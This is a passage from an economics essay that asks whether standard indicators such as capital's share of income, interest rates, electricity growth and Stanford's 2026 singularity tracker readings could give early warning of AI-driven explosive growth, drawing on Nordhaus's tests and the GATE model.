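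*GATE* connects this cost to the development of AI. A planner divides output among consumption, chips, research on hardware and software, and ordinary capital. The share of tasks that AI can do rises with the computation used to train the largest model, by the same number of percentage points for each tenfold increase. The pace of automation depends largely on the range of training computation between the next task to be automated and the last. If effective computation grows tenfold a year, automation takes four years when that range is four powers of ten, and eight years when it is eight. Tasks are gross complements, so those that still need people limit output until near the end. Once AI can do every task, labour becomes reproducible, and the economy approaches a state in which output grows in step with capital.

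GATE is a tool for comparing assumptions rather than a single forecast. It leaves out AI's effect on research outside computing, which Epoch AI thinks may make its projections far too conservative. It also leaves out shortages of training data and doesn't distinguish physical from cognitive tasks, both of which could make its automation too fast. By default, its planner knows how automation will proceed and counts all the benefits of research. Users can add uncertainty or lower the return to research, and either change slows investment.

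### Why output data can look normal until the crossing

A technology that nobody uses adds nothing to GDP. In Hansen and Prescott's simulation, factory productivity rises eightfold while no one uses it, so output is unaffected. Even with perfect measurements of farm output, a statistician in that economy could not tell how close the first factory was.

Today's AI is already in use, and its development shows up as investment. But the abilities that would matter most for growth don't exist yet, and partial success may not reveal whether they are near. GATE's uncertainty option models this problem by giving investors several possible curves relating computation to automation. The curves are identical at first, but one continues to full automation while the others level off. Until they separate, data on past automation can't show which one the economy is on.

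The cost of the unused technology can give more warning than output can. A robot is worth building when replacing one worker costs less than w/r, the yearly wage divided by the yearly rental rate of capital. At a rental rate of 11 percent, that limit is about nine years' wages. Suppose the cost is now ten times the limit and wages rise by 2 percent a year. Robots would then become worth building in about 14 years if the cost halves every five years, and in about three years if it halves every year.

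That works only if the cost is for a robot that can do the job. Binder notes that the company Unitree sells a child-sized humanoid for about $13,500, far less than nine years' wages. But a robot that can't replace anybody has an infinite cost per worker replaced, whatever its price. If better software made it competent, that cost would fall straight from infinity to a few thousand dollars.

Tracking costs task by task reduces this problem. Binder says AI is already far cheaper than people for transcription and routine translation. The most useful series would be the share of all wages that goes to work machines could do equally well for less. Nobody publishes this series, and Jones and Tonetti's chatbot estimates show how hard it would be to compile.

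### Nordhaus's tests

Without such a series, economists look for the threshold's effects in ordinary statistics. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015, final version 2021), Nordhaus proposed several tests of whether information technology was about to make growth rise sharply, and concluded that the singularity was not near. According to *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a summary on a discussion forum, he meant not before 2100. Trammell and Korinek reported in September 2025 that unpublished work by one of them, with data up to 2025, leaves Nordhaus's conclusions unchanged.

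Nordhaus regarded substitution between capital and labour as the key question, and found that the two were still gross complements, with an elasticity of substitution below 1. Sebastian Gechert and colleagues reached the same conclusion in a 2022 review of the evidence, though Thomas Piketty and Gabriel Zucman have argued that the elasticity is already above 1. The estimates cited by Jones and Tonetti range from 0.3 to 0.7, so even the highest would have to rise by more than 40 percent to reach 1. But such estimates describe the machines that firms already use. In the robot model, the elasticity is exactly 1 until the first robot becomes profitable and infinite afterwards, so even a perfect measurement beforehand would give no warning.

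Capital's share of income should also rise towards 100 percent as machines replace people. Nordhaus found only a modest increase, which other causes could easily explain. The robot example with a cost that halves every five years shows how large a move to expect:

| Years after the first robot | Output growth | Capital's share of income | Capital per unit of yearly output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 percent | 33 percent | 3.0 |
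| 2 | 3.2 percent | 41 percent | 3.0 |
| 5 | 5 percent | 53 percent | 2.8 |
| 10 | 10 percent | 72 percent | 2.3 |

Capital's share rises by about 7 points in the first two years, when growth is still within the range of an ordinary boom. If the robot's cost stays constant, the share rises by about 10 points in 20 years, while growth rises only from 2.0 to 2.2 percent. In this model, the crossing shows up in income shares before it shows up in growth, but only after it has happened.

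These indicators could also fail to show a rise in growth. Trammell and Korinek describe an economy in which machines build machines without people, but making consumer goods still takes both capital and labour, which each earn a fixed share of the income. If capital grows by 30 percent a year and has an exponent of one third in the production of consumer goods, consumption grows by 10 percent a year while labour's share of income from those goods stays the same. They treat this as a special case because it requires the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour in consumer goods to be exactly 1.

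Nordhaus also tested for a rise, perhaps an accelerating one, in capital per unit of output. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*, a set of indicators based on his tests, leaves this one out because the ratio could move either way. It might rise at first if firms accumulate machines before the machines raise output much, but once capital drives growth, each unit of capital would probably produce more, which would lower the ratio. The ratio falls in the table, but it could rise in official statistics if statisticians counted each improved robot as more capital.

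Information technology's share of capital should rise too, but Nordhaus found that it was not rising rapidly. Trammell and Korinek put spending on information-processing equipment at $0.5 trillion in 2024, less than 2 percent of US GDP. This test is better suited to detecting a takeoff that starts in AI research than one in which machines build machines. In the maximum-growth economy described above, electronics rises from 1 to 6 percent of output and data centres account for only half a percent. Machinery, metals and construction, which the test doesn't cover, expand far more.

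Nordhaus found that productivity growth was slowing when it should have been speeding up. He also looked for productivity gains that the national accounts leave out. More recently, Epoch AI's 2026 report *The Nvidia-sized hole in US GDP statistics* estimates that official figures understate US growth by about 0.3 percentage points because they miss most of the income that the chip designer Nvidia generates in the United States. It says the gap could widen to 2 points by 2028.

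### The readings for 2026

Stanford Digital Economy Lab kept three of Nordhaus's tests and added others. It compares each indicator's average over the latest year with the range one would expect from its behaviour up to 2019. A reading in the top fifth of that range counts as mild evidence of a transformation, one in the top twentieth as strong evidence, and one in the bottom fifth as evidence against. The update of 1 July 2026 gives these verdicts:

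| Verdict | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong evidence | capital's share of income; software and research as a share of business capital |
| Mild evidence | ten-year real interest rate; information-processing share of equipment; software's share of software and research capital; growth of electricity generation |
| Neutral | growth of output, TFP, labour productivity and energy use; capital's share along the electronics supply chain; the highest such share in any industry |
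| Evidence against | none |

Six of the twelve indicators are in the top fifth, where two or three would be by chance if nothing unusual were happening and the indicators were independent. But several of them measure nearly the same thing. The method also compares each indicator with its 2010 level, so a series that was already rising before 2019 eventually counts as strong evidence merely by continuing to rise. This applies to both of the "strong" indicators, which the lab notes are continuing historical upward trends. That explains how Trammell and Korinek could call the rise in capital's share modest when it counts as strong on the tracker. The lab itself sees no decisive evidence of transformation.

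The supply-chain indicators deserve more attention than the broad capital share. They measure how much of each dollar spent on a product goes to owners of capital, both at the firm that sells it and throughout its supply chain. Suppose an electronics firm pays 35 cents of each dollar to its owners and 25 to its workers, and spends 40 on parts. If the parts makers and their suppliers pay half of what they receive to capital, the total is 55 cents. At 100 cents, the product would need no human labour at any stage, and machines could reproduce themselves. The actual figure for electronics is flat or falling slightly. *Explosive growth from substitution* calls the labour share of the AI supply chain the most uncertain variable in judging how close explosive growth is, and says there has been no serious research on it.

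Interest rates are the only forward-looking indicator here. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, so they demand higher interest. In the standard theory, each additional point of expected growth raises the real rate by η points, where η is between one and two. If investors were sure that consumption growth would rise from 2 to 30 percent for the last two years of a ten-year bond, average expected growth would be 5.6 points higher and the yield would rise by between 5.6 and 11 points. A one-in-ten chance of the same boom would add only about 0.4 points if η is 1. Rates are now elevated but not clearly outside their historical range, which is evidence against a widely shared expectation of explosive growth within ten years but doesn't rule out a modest probability of it.

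Heavy investment in data centres is also an ambiguous sign of takeoff. Information-processing equipment is back to the share of business equipment it had in the early 2000s, after the dot-com boom, and no takeoff followed then. Building a data centre adds to measured investment whether or not the AI in it makes anyone more productive. Trammell and Korinek cite a 2025 study by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard that found only modest productivity gains from language models. A later rise in productivity would distinguish a profitable boom from a wasteful one, but official figures so far show no such rise.

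The main positions imply different readings, and most of them would have to move a long way:

| Position | What would support it | Present reading |
|---|---|---|
| Robots that can do most jobs have become worth building | cost per worker replaced below about nine years' wages; capital's share up about 7 points in two years if costs fall fast | cheap robots that can't yet do most jobs; capital's share on its old trend |
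| Machines are reproducing themselves | capital's share of the electronics supply chain heading for 100 percent; machinery rising from 1 towards 17 percent of output; electricity growing 15 to 19 percent a year | supply-chain share flat; slight uptick in electricity |
| AI research accelerates by itself | each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raises research effort by about 15 percent | 4 to 9 percent, very uncertain |
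| Bottlenecks keep growth moderate | machines take over about 2 percent of remaining human tasks a year and growth stays near 2 or 3 percent, even as AI improves greatly | consistent so far |

Growth of 30 percent a year would require a rate of about 17 percent in the last row. The electricity figures correspond to a doubling in four to five years, as in the posts' more realistic scenarios.

Output growth is a late signal in all of these cases. If its yearly average normally has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, it must be 3.3 points above normal to count as strong evidence on the Stanford scale. In the robot example, growth reaches that level about five years after the first robot, by which time capital's share has risen by 20 points. An accounting gap of 2 points could delay the signal further.

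The readings are fairly good evidence that machines aren't yet reproducing themselves on a large scale, but much weaker evidence about automated research. Trammell and Korinek point out that a takeoff driven by research could transform the economy with minimal advance warning in conventional indicators. Normal data therefore can't refute this theory, but GDP can't support it either, because the theory fits any GDP figure. The case for it depends on measurements inside AI companies, where the capital share of research spending is rising quickly but the strength of the feedback is still a rough estimate.

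Even if research took off without warning, the physical economy would take time to follow. Investors would first bid up the prices of machinery and construction work, and Binder expects that factory employment might rise during the boom. Unless the research also produced much faster ways of building, those prices would rise some years before total output doubled.
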